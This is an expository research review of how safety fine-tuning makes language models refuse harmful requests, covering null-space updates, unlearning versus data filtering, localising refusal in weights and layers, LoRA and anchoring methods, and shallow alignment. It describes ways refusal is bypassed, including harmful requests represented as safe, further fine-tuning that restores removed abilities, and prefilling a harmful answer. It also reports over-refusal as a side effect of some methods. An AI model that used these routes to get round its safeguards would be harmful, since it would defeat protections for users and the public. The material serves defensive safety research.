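To refuse unsafe requests, a model has to judge what a request is for, which it doesn't need to do to avoid toxic words. Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied refusal in small transformers trained on an artificial language. Each input combines a task with some material to apply it to, and the combination determines whether the input is unsafe. In English, for example, "design a bomb" is unsafe, but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not. Safety training taught the models to answer unsafe inputs with a special empty token. The researchers compared supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a form of unlearning that also lowers the probability of the bad response.

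Their main result involves the null space of a matrix, which is the set of vectors that the matrix multiplies to zero. Take the matrix

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The null space of $W$ consists of the multiples of $(1,-2)$, since $2\times1+1\times(-2)=0$. The null space of the transposed matrix $W^{\top}$ consists of the multiples of $(0,1)$. $W$ can never produce output in this direction, because the second number of its output is always zero.

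In the safety-trained models, the update $\Delta W$ moved the activations of unsafe inputs into the null space of $W^{\top}$, and had almost no effect on safe inputs. In other words, it gave unsafe inputs a component that the original matrix could not produce. To continue the example, let the second number of the input represent how harmful the request looks, and let the update be

$$\Delta W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}$$

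| Request | Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $(1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ |
| Harmful and represented as harmful | $(1,1)$ | $(3,0)$ | $(3,3)$ |
| Harmful but represented as safe | $(1,0)$ | $(2,0)$ | $(2,0)$ |

Later layers can use the new second number as a signal to refuse. The first number is unchanged, so the layer still computes everything it did before.

In the artificial language, safe and unsafe activations formed separate clusters, which were further apart in the later layers. DPO and unlearning separated them more than supervised fine-tuning did. Jain and colleagues also scaled the update up and down, which changed how the models treated unsafe inputs but had little effect on safe ones. They found similar patterns when comparing the pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. The chat versions had also gone through other kinds of training,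 so safety training may not be responsible for all of the difference.

This mechanism fails if the earlier layers represent a harmful request as a safe one, as in the last row of the table. The update then has no effect and the model answers. Jain and colleagues observed this in the artificial language, where the harmful inputs that got past safety training had activations close to those of safe inputs. Some used task symbols that had never appeared in safety training but meant the same as symbols that had, much as a request might arrive in a new language. They examined only inputs that had succeeded, so the result helps explain failures but does not show how common they are.

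A bypass of this kind can be broad. If a model learned a general representation of harm in pretraining, safety training could attach refusal to that representation, and the model would then refuse kinds of harmful requests that the safety data did not include. How broadly the bypass applies depends on how accurately the earlier layers detect harm.

### What would count as removal

*Position* (2026), a paper on the meaning of "machine unlearning", requires an unlearned model to be approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data in question. The model must therefore also lose any useful abilities that came from that data. The paper classes methods designed to keep those abilities as suppression, editing or alignment.

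A model can retain an ability even when it gives nearly the same outputs as a model that never had it. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. To remove the Korean, they trained this bilingual model to reproduce the outputs of an "oracle" trained only on the English, until the two models' outputs were almost identical in both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the bilingual model recovered the language much faster than the oracle learned it.

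A third model, which started from random weights and learned to reproduce the same outputs, was about as slow as the oracle. The researchers got the same pattern when they tried to remove multiplication and division from a model that could do arithmetic. Testing the models' answers before this further training would have shown almost no difference between them.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, help to explain why abilities survive. They trained a model on English and French, then on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after that. If French text returned to the training data before the representation deteriorated, the model recovered the language immediately, but it relearned French much more slowly if the text returned later. In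 an artificial grammar, representations of forbidden rules persisted for orders of magnitude more steps than the use of those rules.

They attribute the delay to the difference between a steady push and random drift. Since Adam moves each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step, a weight moves a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps if the steps all point the same way. If their directions are random, it moves only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to cover a distance $d$ is therefore

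$$t_{\text{steady}}\approx\frac{d}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\left(\frac{d}{\eta}\right)^{2}$$

Tripling the learning rate should make a steady change 3 times faster and a random one 9 times faster. In the artificial grammar, the suppression of forbidden rules scaled like a steady change, while the loss of their representations scaled like a random one. Training pushed the model to stop using the rules, but only noise degraded its representations of them. Adding a pull towards the pretrained weights could preserve the representations without slowing the suppression.

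If the same rule applies to safety training, hidden abilities would last a very long time at low learning rates. Mukherjee and colleagues used a rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, 200 times lower than the usual rate in the artificial grammar, so the drift would take 40,000 times as many steps. This extrapolation is rough because Luo and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning on a narrower range of text, mostly in small models, and in code models of up to 1.5 billion parameters saw the delay only in some cases.

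### How quickly abilities return

Researchers cannot tell from a model's outputs alone whether an ability is gone, so they train the model on the removed topic and measure how quickly the ability returns. The fair comparison is with a model that never learned the topic, because any capable model can learn something from new data.

Two groups used this test to compare unlearning with filtering, which removes documents on a topic before pretraining. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, tried to remove medicine from models with up to about a billion parameters. Both included Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which is applied after pretraining and pushes a model's activations on the unwanted topic towards a random vector. The table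 gives the number of tokens of further training that each model needed to match an unfiltered model on the removed topic:

| Study | Method | Tokens to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues | RMU | 13 million |
| | Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| | Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
| | Confining biology to certain weights, then deleting them | 92 million |
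| Glarou and Jaggi (largest model) | Filtering out medical documents | 0.10 million |
| | The same filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million |
| | Filtering out individual medical tokens | 0.23 million |
| | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | 2.09 million |

Researchers rarely know which parameters hold an ability. With the method that confines biology to certain weights, they know because they chose those weights in advance. They reserved some neurons and attention heads in every layer and let examples labelled as biology update only those. After pretraining, they set the reserved weights to zero. The method made training on other subjects about 6% less efficient.

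Filtering was far more durable than RMU in Shilov and colleagues' study but gave little protection in Glarou and Jaggi's. Glarou and Jaggi measured recovery by how well a model predicts medical research articles, and a model might improve at that quickly just by picking up their style and vocabulary. Their filter may also have left medical material in other documents. Their own method uses about one in every 50 pretraining steps to make the model worse at predicting medical documents. This made recovery about 20 times slower than with filtering alone, but recovery still took only 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of what the model saw in pretraining. Recovery times therefore depend heavily on the test and are comparable only within a study.

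O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *Deep Ignorance*. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters after filtering out text related to biological threats. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of further training on the removed topic. By comparison, O'Brien and colleagues report that within several hundred steps, further training can consistently undo existing methods applied after pretraining.

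Further training on harmless data is a more telling test. Data that doesn't cover a topic cannot teach it, so if the ability returns, the knowledge must have been in the weights all along. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on ordinary Wikipedia text. This quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on harmful inputs, but the filtered models still lacked the harmful knowledge. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) reports that training on 400 examples of ordinary instructions raised the success rate of harmful requests to about 40% in a model that had supposedly forgotten how to answer them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) also found that unlearned models tend to recover forgotten content after training on harmless data that does not contain it.

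Distillation, which trains one model to reproduce another's outputs, can turn suppression into something closer to removal. Lee, Foote and colleagues applied standard unlearning methods and then distilled each result into a model with random weights. The new model learned the behaviour it was shown but not the hidden ability, and in some cases it resisted relearning almost as well as a model trained on filtered data. The random weights are essential, because the bilingual model in their earlier experiment also learned to reproduce a safe model's outputs but kept its Korean ability.

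Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its scale and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A larger $\alpha$ made relearning slower but the repair longer. At its strongest, the method matched the robustness of perfect filtering with 60% to 80% of the computation. In Gemma 2 2B, a more realistic test, it slowed relearning but lowered the score on a general knowledge test by 4.88%. Lee, Foote and colleagues think that more repair training would reduce this cost.

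### Abilities that filtering does not remove

Filtering seems to work for knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, but much less well for tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist further training better than unfiltered ones. O'Brien's group suggests that a model can be toxic, or try to comply with a harmful request, without any precise knowledge that a filter could remove. So although filtering worked in biology, it might not have prevented the toxicity that Lee and colleagues studied in GPT-2.

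A model can also use knowledge from its prompt that it never learned in training. When O'Brien and colleagues put a relevant passage in the prompt, their filtered models answered questions about biological threats well. Circuit breaking prevented this, so bypassing an ability can protect against something that removing it does not. Combining circuit breaking with filtering gave better protection than either alone on several tests, but no combination held up when the researchers both trained the model further and supplied the passage.

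Removing knowledge from a model does not appear to make refusal harder to teach. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical tokens from the pretraining data of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest filtered model did no better on medical text than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. It still learned to refuse medical questions, and it generalised from its refusal training better than an unfiltered model did.

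Many harmful actions require no special knowledge. An agent that deletes files or sends a threatening email uses the same skills as one doing ordinary office work, and removing those skills would make it useless for that work. Developers therefore have to rely on the model detecting harmful uses and bypassing the skills in those cases.

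## Where refusal is located in the network

If a small part of the network produced a model's refusals, a developer could train only that part and protect it from later changes. Several research groups claim to have found such a safety region, meaning a subset of weights, neurons or layers that carries the model's safety behaviour. (Later sections cover similar claims about particular experts in mixture-of-experts models, and about editing a few weights to extend refusal to more languages.)

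### Compact weights and compact directions

In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) looked for weights that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. These made up about 3% of the weights in two Llama 2 chat models. The models' safety depended heavily on them, but their ordinary abilities depended on them only slightly.

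Other groups studied activations instead of weights. According to *Localizing Safety Alignment* (Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari, 2026), Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that refusal depends strongly on a single direction in each model's activation space, while Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found several such directions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) also disputes the single-direction account.

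Weights in many layers can contribute to a single direction in activation space, as they did when DPO made GPT-2 less toxic. Refusal could therefore depend on one direction without being confined to a small part of the network's weights.

Finding what a behaviour depends on is also a hard way to locate it, because a behaviour can depend on parts that don't produce it, as a house's lights depend on a fuse. A stronger test is whether a part of the network can produce refusals in a model that doesn't otherwise refuse.

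### Copying weights from a safety-trained model

Zong and colleagues took a safety-trained model and a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They copied selected weights from the first into the second and counted how often the hybrid refused harmful requests.

The researchers did this for two pairs of models. The first pair was RealSafe-R1-7B, whose safety training used about 15,000 examples, and the reasoning model it came from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. The second pair was saferlhf_ultra_sft and Llama 3.1 8B. From each of three public test sets, they kept up to 30 requests that the safety-trained model refused and its counterpart answered, so copying every weight should give about 30 refusals and copying none should give about zero. They read all the answers themselves and counted only explicit refusals.

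| Pair | Weights copied | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RealSafe | Attention, all layers | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| | MLP, all layers | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| | Both, first half of the layers | 8 | 11 | 10 |
| | Both, second half of the layers | 9 | 11 | 18 |
| Llama | Attention, all layers | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| | MLP, all layers | 21 | 4 | 17 |
| | Both, first half of the layers | 18 | 2 | 10 |
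| | Both, second half of the layers | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. On a larger set of 100 requests built for the RealSafe pair, the MLP weights restored 61 refusals and the attention weights restored 8. However, the MLP blocks contain about seven times as many weights as attention in the RealSafe pair and four times as many in the Llama pair. In the RealSafe pair, they restored between 2.7 and 8.5 times as many refusals, which is roughly in proportion to their size. So most of the transferable refusal is in the MLP blocks, but this may be largely because they contain most of the weights.

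#### Layers 8 to 11

Zong and colleagues then divided the MLP blocks into groups of four layers and copied one group at a time. They also ran a greedy search, which started with the group that restored the most refusals and repeatedly added whichever remaining group helped most until all were copied. Layers 8 to 11 (counting from zero) were the first group chosen in all six searches, one for each combination of pair and test set.

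The counts behind this result are small. In the Llama pair, layers 8 to 11 restored 2, 0 and 1 refusals out of 30. In the RealSafe pair, the same layers restored 7, 3 and 10. But four other groups of layers also restored 3 on SGXSTest, and layers 16 to 19 restored 9 on AdvBench. Zong and colleagues broke ties by counting safe answers that were not explicit refusals.

The results are clearer in the larger set, where layers 8 to 11 restored the most refusals, 13 out of 100, followed by layers 20 to 23 with 11. The average for a group was about 8. Copying both attention and MLP weights restored 44 refusals when done in the second half of the network, but only 24 in the first half, which includes layers 8 to 11. Layers 8 to 11 may matter somewhat more than others, but they account for only a small share of the refusals in this model.

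#### How the groups combine

The value of a group depends heavily on which others are present. On the 100 requests, the greedy search restored the following numbers of refusals:

| Groups copied | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 13 | 29 | 42 | 52 | 54 | 64 | 61 |

The second group added 16 refusals, although it restored no more than 7 on its own. The Llama pair has a more extreme case on TwinPrompt, where seven of the eight groups together restored 12 refusals and all eight restored 21. The last group added, layers 20 to 23, had restored none by itself. A search that ranks parts one at a time can therefore put an important part last. We would expect this if refusal takes several steps in different layers and no step achieves much without the others.

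Zong and colleagues also stress that adding a group can reduce refusals, which happened in five of the six searches. Some of these drops are probably noise, because the models' answers were partly random. For example, all three RealSafe searches end with the same hybrid, which contains every group, but it wrongly refused 3, 3 and 6 of 30 harmless requests. Three of the five drops were only one or two refusals. The other two, from 24 to 19 and from 8 to 4, are harder to attribute to noise.

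The same problem affects the attempt to narrow the location further. In the RealSafe pair, copying layer 8 alone restored more refusals than copying layer 9, 10 or 11 alone. Copying layers 8 and 10 together restored 7 refusals on TwinPrompt, as many as copying the whole group, but none on SGXSTest.

#### What else the weights carry

Copying the MLP weights also copied over-refusal. For the larger test, Zong and colleagues collected 100 harmless requests that RealSafe wrongly refused and its counterpart answered. The MLP hybrid refused 33 of them and the attention hybrid refused 2. Because the requests were selected for RealSafe's refusals, 33% does not measure the MLP hybrid's over-refusal rate in ordinary use. The Llama pair showed no over-refusal on TwinPrompt, but filtering left only five harmless requests.

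The filtering also limits what the experiment reveals about gaps in safety training, because it removed every harmful request that the safety-trained model failed to refuse. The results therefore concern where refusal is located when training works, and we can't tell from them whether the same weights would handle other requests. For the Llama pair, Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model as a fine-tuned version of the instruct variant of Llama 3.1 8B, but list its counterpart simply as Llama 3.1 8B. If the counterpart is the pretrained model, the copied weights also carry ordinary training in following instructions.

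### Whether different data lead to the same region

If a model has a fixed safety region, researchers should find the same one whichever harmful requests they use to look for it. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published methods and ten datasets for each. They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of weights that all the regions share divided by the number that appear in at least one:

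$$\text{IoU}(S_1,\dots,S_n)=\frac{|S_1\cap S_2\cap\dots\cap S_n|}{|S_1\cup S_2\cup\dots\cup S_n|}$$

Identical regions have an IoU of 1, and regions with no weights in common have an IoU of 0. If one region consists of weights 1 to 4 and another of weights 3 to 6, they share two weights out of six, so the IoU is 0.33.

Li and colleagues also used each method to find the weights that matter for ordinary requests, removed these from every safety region and measured the overlap again. Three of the methods gave these results across the models tested:

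| Method | What it selects | IoU of ten regions | After removing weights used for ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, used by Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda, used by Wei and colleagues | Single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of a weight matrix | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | Weights in a small trainable addition to the model | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

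SNIP and Wanda are two ways of scoring weights within one method. The 0.01 figure comes from one model, Mistral 7B. In every other case, the overlap before removal was between 0.28 and 0.72.

#### Comparing the overlap with chance

To judge these figures, suppose that each of $n$ regions contains a random share $p$ of the weights. A given weight is in all of them with probability $p^n$ and in at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$, so the expected overlap is about

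$$\text{IoU}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{p^n}{1-(1-p)^n}$$

For two regions each containing 1% of the weights, the overlap expected by chance is $0.0001/0.0199$, or about 0.005. For ten such regions, it is about $10^{-19}$. In a model with 7 billion weights, we would not expect even one weight to be in all ten. The measured overlap for regions of this size in Llama 2 7B was 0.29 with SNIP and 0.57 with Wanda, far above chance.

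An IoU of 0.29 also indicates more agreement than it might seem to, because a weight missing from just one region is excluded from the intersection. For ten regions of equal size, the weights common to all ten make up between 31% and 80% of each region. The share is 31% if each remaining weight is in nine regions, and 80% if each is in only one.

But much of this overlap may have nothing to do with safety. SNIP and Wanda both score a weight by multiplying its size by a measure of how the model uses it. The size is the same for every dataset, so large weights will tend to score highly whatever the requests are about. This fits the drop in overlap when Li and colleagues removed the weights used for ordinary tasks. With both regions set at 1% of the weights, the IoU fell from 0.29 to 0.20 for SNIP and from 0.57 to 0.31 for Wanda. A fairer baseline than chance would be the overlap among regions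 found from ten sets of unrelated harmless requests.

#### How the choice of requests matters

Li and colleagues applied SafeNeuron to Llama 3 8B, adding ten datasets one at a time. Nine came from the same larger collection, and the tenth was the one used by the method's original developers. The overlap seemed to settle across the nine similar datasets, and adding the last one reduced it by only 3.3%. But when they added the original developers' dataset last, the overlap fell by 23.7%. If they had used only the similar datasets, they might have concluded that the region was stable.

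They also built datasets that each covered one kind of harm, such as cybercrime, drugs or violence. The regions found by SNIP and Wanda tended to be more similar for kinds of harm that were closer in meaning, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.77, though some of these are based on ten pairs and are not statistically significant. With SafeNeuron the correlation was weak, at 0.12 to 0.28. A region found from one kind of request may therefore leave out weights that matter for another, at least for some methods.

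The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a range of neighbouring layers. Its first step measures where a model's activations begin to differ between harmful and harmless requests, and Li and colleagues found the same pattern with all ten datasets. The second step finds the exact range by scaling the weights of different layers and counting refusals. Li and colleagues could not reproduce the published results for this step. In Llama 3, the peaks that should mark the end of the range fell at layers 13, 16 and 28, depending on the data. The place where a model starts to distinguish harmful requests therefore seems much more stable than the set of weights that makes it refuse them.

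Researchers also disagree about whether freezing a region preserves safety. Wei and colleagues found that freezing the weights they had identified helped only against small later changes, and suggested that further training may create new pathways around them. Li and colleagues note, however, that two other groups reported preserving safety during fine-tuning by freezing the regions they had identified.

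Li and colleagues suggest that the overlap may be low because safety has no fixed region, because the region has no clear boundary, or because other neurons take over when a developer freezes some of them. If the last explanation is right, many different subsets of neurons could each be enough to produce refusals. A developer would then need to find only a part of the model in which training works, rather than a single correct region.

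### Training a low-rank update

The usual way to train a small part of a model is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It freezes a weight matrix $W$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns and adds the product of two much smaller matrices:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ scales the update. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions the update can affect. If $W$ is 4,096 by 4,096, it has about 16.8 million weights, but rank-1 LoRA trains only 8,192 numbers.

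With a rank of 1, $A$ is a single row $a$ and $B$ is a single column $b$, so the update adds $\alpha(a\cdot x)\,b$ to the layer's output. The row $a$ determines which inputs the update responds to, and $b$ determines the direction it adds to the output. The update can still change every weight in $W$, because every entry of $BA$ may be non-zero. LoRA therefore restricts the directions of a change but does not restrict the change to a safety region.

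Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, used LoRA to teach three reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests. Training all the weights on harmful requests paired with refusals made the models safer but worse at reasoning. LoRA made them about as safe while largely preserving their scores in mathematics, science and programming.

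They then looked for the smallest update that worked. A rank of 1 was enough, and so was adapting the MLP blocks without attention. Adapting only the up-projection, one of the three matrices in each MLP block, gave an even better balance between safety and reasoning. Training 16 middle layers was often enough, while training early or late layers gave worse results. Training all the weights produced an update with a stable rank of roughly 40 to 100 in most layers of the largest model, so it affected many more directions than seem necessary for refusal.

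Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain the result with a simplified linear model. Suppose that safety needs one direction and the developer allows 16. The 15 spare directions can interfere with existing abilities, and the damage is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\text{number of spare directions}}{\text{number of directions the existing ability uses}}$$

Reasoning presumably uses many directions, which makes it relatively tolerant of the spare directions. Under this theory, LoRA should work less well when the ability to be preserved uses fewer directions. Consistent with this, LoRA was no longer effective for safety training on an ordinary instruction-tuned model. The title's claim therefore applies to reasoning models, not to safety training in general.

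Xue and Mirzasoleiman used direct harmful questions in their experiments and deliberately left out requests disguised to get past refusal. The other tests measured reasoning, so a model that had begun to refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous could still have scored well.

### Starting from a safety subspace

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, tried to choose the directions before training. Their method, SAILS, uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of features:

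$$h\approx\sum_i a_i\,d_i$$

Each feature $i$ has a fixed direction $d_i$, and its strength $a_i$ is zero for most inputs. There are far more features (about 16,000 for the Gemma 2 models) than entries in $h$, which allows many features to each represent a single recognisable concept, such as privacy or moral judgement.

SAILS compares the average strength of each feature on safe and unsafe responses. It keeps the features that differ most and combines their directions into a smaller set of perpendicular ones, which span the safety subspace. It then uses these as the starting values of $B$ in LoRA, which normally begins with no information about safety. Taking the difference between the average activations on safe and unsafe responses would be simpler, but it yields only one direction, and safety may depend on several.

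The table gives the harmlessness rate, which is the share of responses to harmful requests that a judge rates as safe. The last column gives the rate for the version of each model that its developer had already trained for chat.

| Model | Before training | All weights trained | Ordinary LoRA | SAILS | Developer's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% | 89.2% | 87.6% | 96.8% | 94.6% |
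| Gemma 2 9B | 57.6% | 92.2% | 92.4% | 99.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 99.2% | 97.8% |

SAILS trained a number of parameters equal to only about 0.2% of each model's weights. But although starting in the safety subspace helped, its best version could leave that subspace during training, and by the end the directions in $B$ had turned by about 41 to 54 degrees. When Wang and colleagues added a penalty that kept training closer to the subspace, the harmlessness rate of the smallest model fell from 96.8% to 95.2%.

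#### One layer or many

Wang and colleagues also varied which of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B they trained:

| Layers trained | Harmlessness rate |
|---|---|
| Layer 5 | 95.4% |
| Layer 15 | 95.4% |
| Layer 20 | 96.2% |
| Layers 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 96.8% |
| All 26 | 92.4% |

Layer 20 alone did better than all 26 layers together, so training more of a network can give a worse result on the same data. Wang and colleagues suggest that layers without information about safety add noise to the subspace. But layer 20 was barely better than layer 5, so its result is weak evidence that refusal is located in the later layers.

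The success of the change at layer 5 is rather puzzling, because Wang and colleagues found that the same model's features hardly separate safe from unsafe responses before layer 7, and separate them almost completely between layers 15 and 23. The change might work because later layers use it only when a request is harmful. Or it might also affect harmless requests, making the model less willing to answer in general. Testing for over-refusal would help distinguish these explanations, but the layer 5 study reports only general tests of knowledge and reasoning.

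Some responses suggest that the model had not learned to refuse in the ordinary sense. When someone asked for help with smuggling, it replied, "Who is your favorite superhero?" Wang and colleagues count changing the subject and expressing confusion as ways the model refuses. Such answers are harmless, so a high harmlessness rate can include many incoherent ones.

SAILS also conflicts with two of the earlier findings about location. It adapts only the output matrices of attention, whereas Zong and colleagues found that most of the refusal they could transfer was in the MLP blocks. This conflict mostly disappears because copying weights shows where a particular training run put refusal, while training a chosen part shows where a developer could have put it. The second conflict is about rank. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found a rank of 1 sufficient, but SAILS reached a harmlessness rate of only 86.2%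 at that rank, compared with 96.8% at a rank of 16. The models and training data differ, so these two results may both be right.

### Keeping fine-tuning near the alignment direction

Companies often fine-tune a safety-trained model for a task of their own, which can weaken its refusals even if the new data is harmless. Anchoring methods try to prevent this by limiting how the weights can move. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, define the alignment direction as the weights of the aligned model minus those of the unaligned model it came from. They split each update $\Delta W$ into a part along this direction and a remainder $\Delta W_\perp$, and penalise the remainder:

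$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\lVert\Delta W_\perp\rVert^2$$

If the alignment direction is $(1,0)$ and the update is $(0.3,0.4)$, the 0.3 along that direction adds no penalty, and the remaining 0.4 adds a penalty of $0.4^2\lambda = 0.16\lambda$.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues chose this design after measuring how far they could move the weights in different directions before safety broke down. They could move the weights 13 to 67 times further along the alignment direction than in the direction of harmful fine-tuning, and they call the safe area a narrow basin.

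The main experiment on AsFT used Llama 2 7B Chat, fine-tuned to classify news articles on 1,000 examples, of which up to 20% were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to an average of 21.52% of harmful requests. With AsFT, this fell to 4.08%, and accuracy on the news task was slightly higher (83.78%, compared with 83.26% after ordinary fine-tuning). Across four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, AsFT reduced the share of unsafe answers from 43.1% to 7.6%.

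It is less clear how much the alignment direction itself contributes. In a space with billions of dimensions, nearly all of a typical update is perpendicular to any one direction, so a penalty on the perpendicular part may work largely by keeping every change small. Yang, Zhang and colleagues found that penalising movement along the alignment direction did not help, but we would expect that whether or not the direction matters, because such a penalty leaves almost all of the update free. Their comparison with Lisa is better evidence that the direction matters, because Lisa limits how far the weights drift but reduced unsafe answers only to 14.48%. Lisa differs from AsFT in other ways too, so a cleaner test would be to repeat AsFT with a random direction in place of the alignment direction.

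In *Alignment-Preserving Fine-Tuning via Fisher-Guided Decomposition and Riemannian-Geodesic Collision Regularization*, Das, Borah and colleagues (2025) do almost the opposite of AsFT, which leaves one direction free and penalises the rest. Their method mainly penalises movement in the most sensitive directions. They measure sensitivity with the Fisher information matrix, which averages products of the loss's gradients. For two weights with sensitivities of 9 and 1, the penalty is $9\Delta_1^2+\Delta_2^2$, so moving the first weight is penalised nine times as much as moving the second by the same amount. They compute the sensitivities from the loss on the new task, then check on separate prompts that moving in the most sensitive directions reduces refusals. They report up to 50% less loss of safety than with ordinary fine-tuning.

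Both methods can preserve only the safety that a model already has. If its original training never taught it to refuse while using a tool, keeping it close to that training will not teach it to. The alignment direction also contains everything else the developer taught the model between its two versions, including how to follow instructions. Das and colleagues test for lost safety with 10,000 single-line prompts, half of them unsafe and half drawn from a test of general knowledge. These prompts can show whether a model still refuses plainly harmful requests, but not whether it behaves safely in a long conversation or over a series of actions.

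### Why the studies disagree about depth

These studies place safety at quite different depths:

| Study | What the researchers did | Most important layers |
|---|---|---|
| Zong and colleagues | Copied MLP weights between models | 8–11, in models with 28 and 32 layers |
| Xue and Mirzasoleiman | Trained only some of the layers | 16 layers in the middle |
| Wang and colleagues | Trained one layer at a time | 20 of 26, with 5 and 15 close behind |
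| Das and colleagues | Looked for updates in directions critical to safety | 25–30, in a model with 30 layers |

Differences between the models may explain some of this, but the studies also measured different things. A change in one layer affects all the later ones, so training can produce refusals by starting with changes to any of many layers. Measurements of sensitivity or transferred refusals can then identify any layer along the path that a particular model uses.

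Training a well-chosen layer would not by itself correct the failure Jain and colleagues found, in which the earlier layers represent a harmful request as a safe one. Li and colleagues' most consistent result was the depth at which models begin to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. But they established it with short written questions, mostly in English, and safety training usually includes plenty of these. It is not known whether the separation appears at the same depth, or at all, for a request in a rarer language or one that arrives through a tool.

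## Why refusal is concentrated in the first words of a response

Safety training changes what a model writes at the start of a response much more than what it writes later. Researchers call this shallow alignment. A shallowly aligned model refuses because it nearly always opens with words such as "I cannot", and it may have learned little about what to do when a response opens differently.

### Measuring depth along a response

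The term comes from Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. They compared chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B with the pretrained base models, one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$ and the first $k-1$ tokens of a response, they computed the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next token $v$:

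$$D_k=\sum_{v}\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{chat}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{base}}(v\mid x,y_{<k})}$$

Suppose a response has two possible openings, a refusal and something else. If the base model gives the refusal a probability of 0.10 and the chat model gives it 0.96, the divergence is about 2.05. If there are also two options at a later point in the response, and the base model gives one of them 0.94 while the chat model gives it 0.95, the divergence there is about 0.001.

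Qi and colleagues compared the predictions of chat models with those of models without safety training on 330 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer. The predictions diverged much more over the first few tokens of the answer than over the rest, where they were similar. When the researchers supplied the beginning of the harmful answer, the share of harmful outputs from the chat models rose from near zero to over 50%.

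Depth along a response is different from depth in layers. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so training cannot change them for the first word but not the hundredth. But the vectors that reach those weights differ between positions, and, as explained earlier, an update affects an input only to the extent that the input resembles the training inputs. A change to all the layers can therefore still be shallow, meaning that it mainly affects the first words of a response. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) links this shallowness to findings that a few attention heads or neurons are responsible for most of a model's safety behaviour, but that behaviour could be concentrated in the first words without being concentrated in a few heads or neurons, or the reverse.

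Other kinds of training may account for some of the difference, as in Jain and colleagues' comparison of pretrained and chat models. *EvalSafetyGap*, a June 2026 survey, also warns that such evidence does not establish that later training affects only a model's style.

### Why late tokens teach the model little

Even before safety training, a model tends to continue a refusal once its response begins with one. Qi and colleagues found that the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of their test requests. When they made its responses begin with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%, and for the Gemma base model it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by making such an opening likely. The chat versions of both models did begin with one of a few stock phrases in about 96% of cases.

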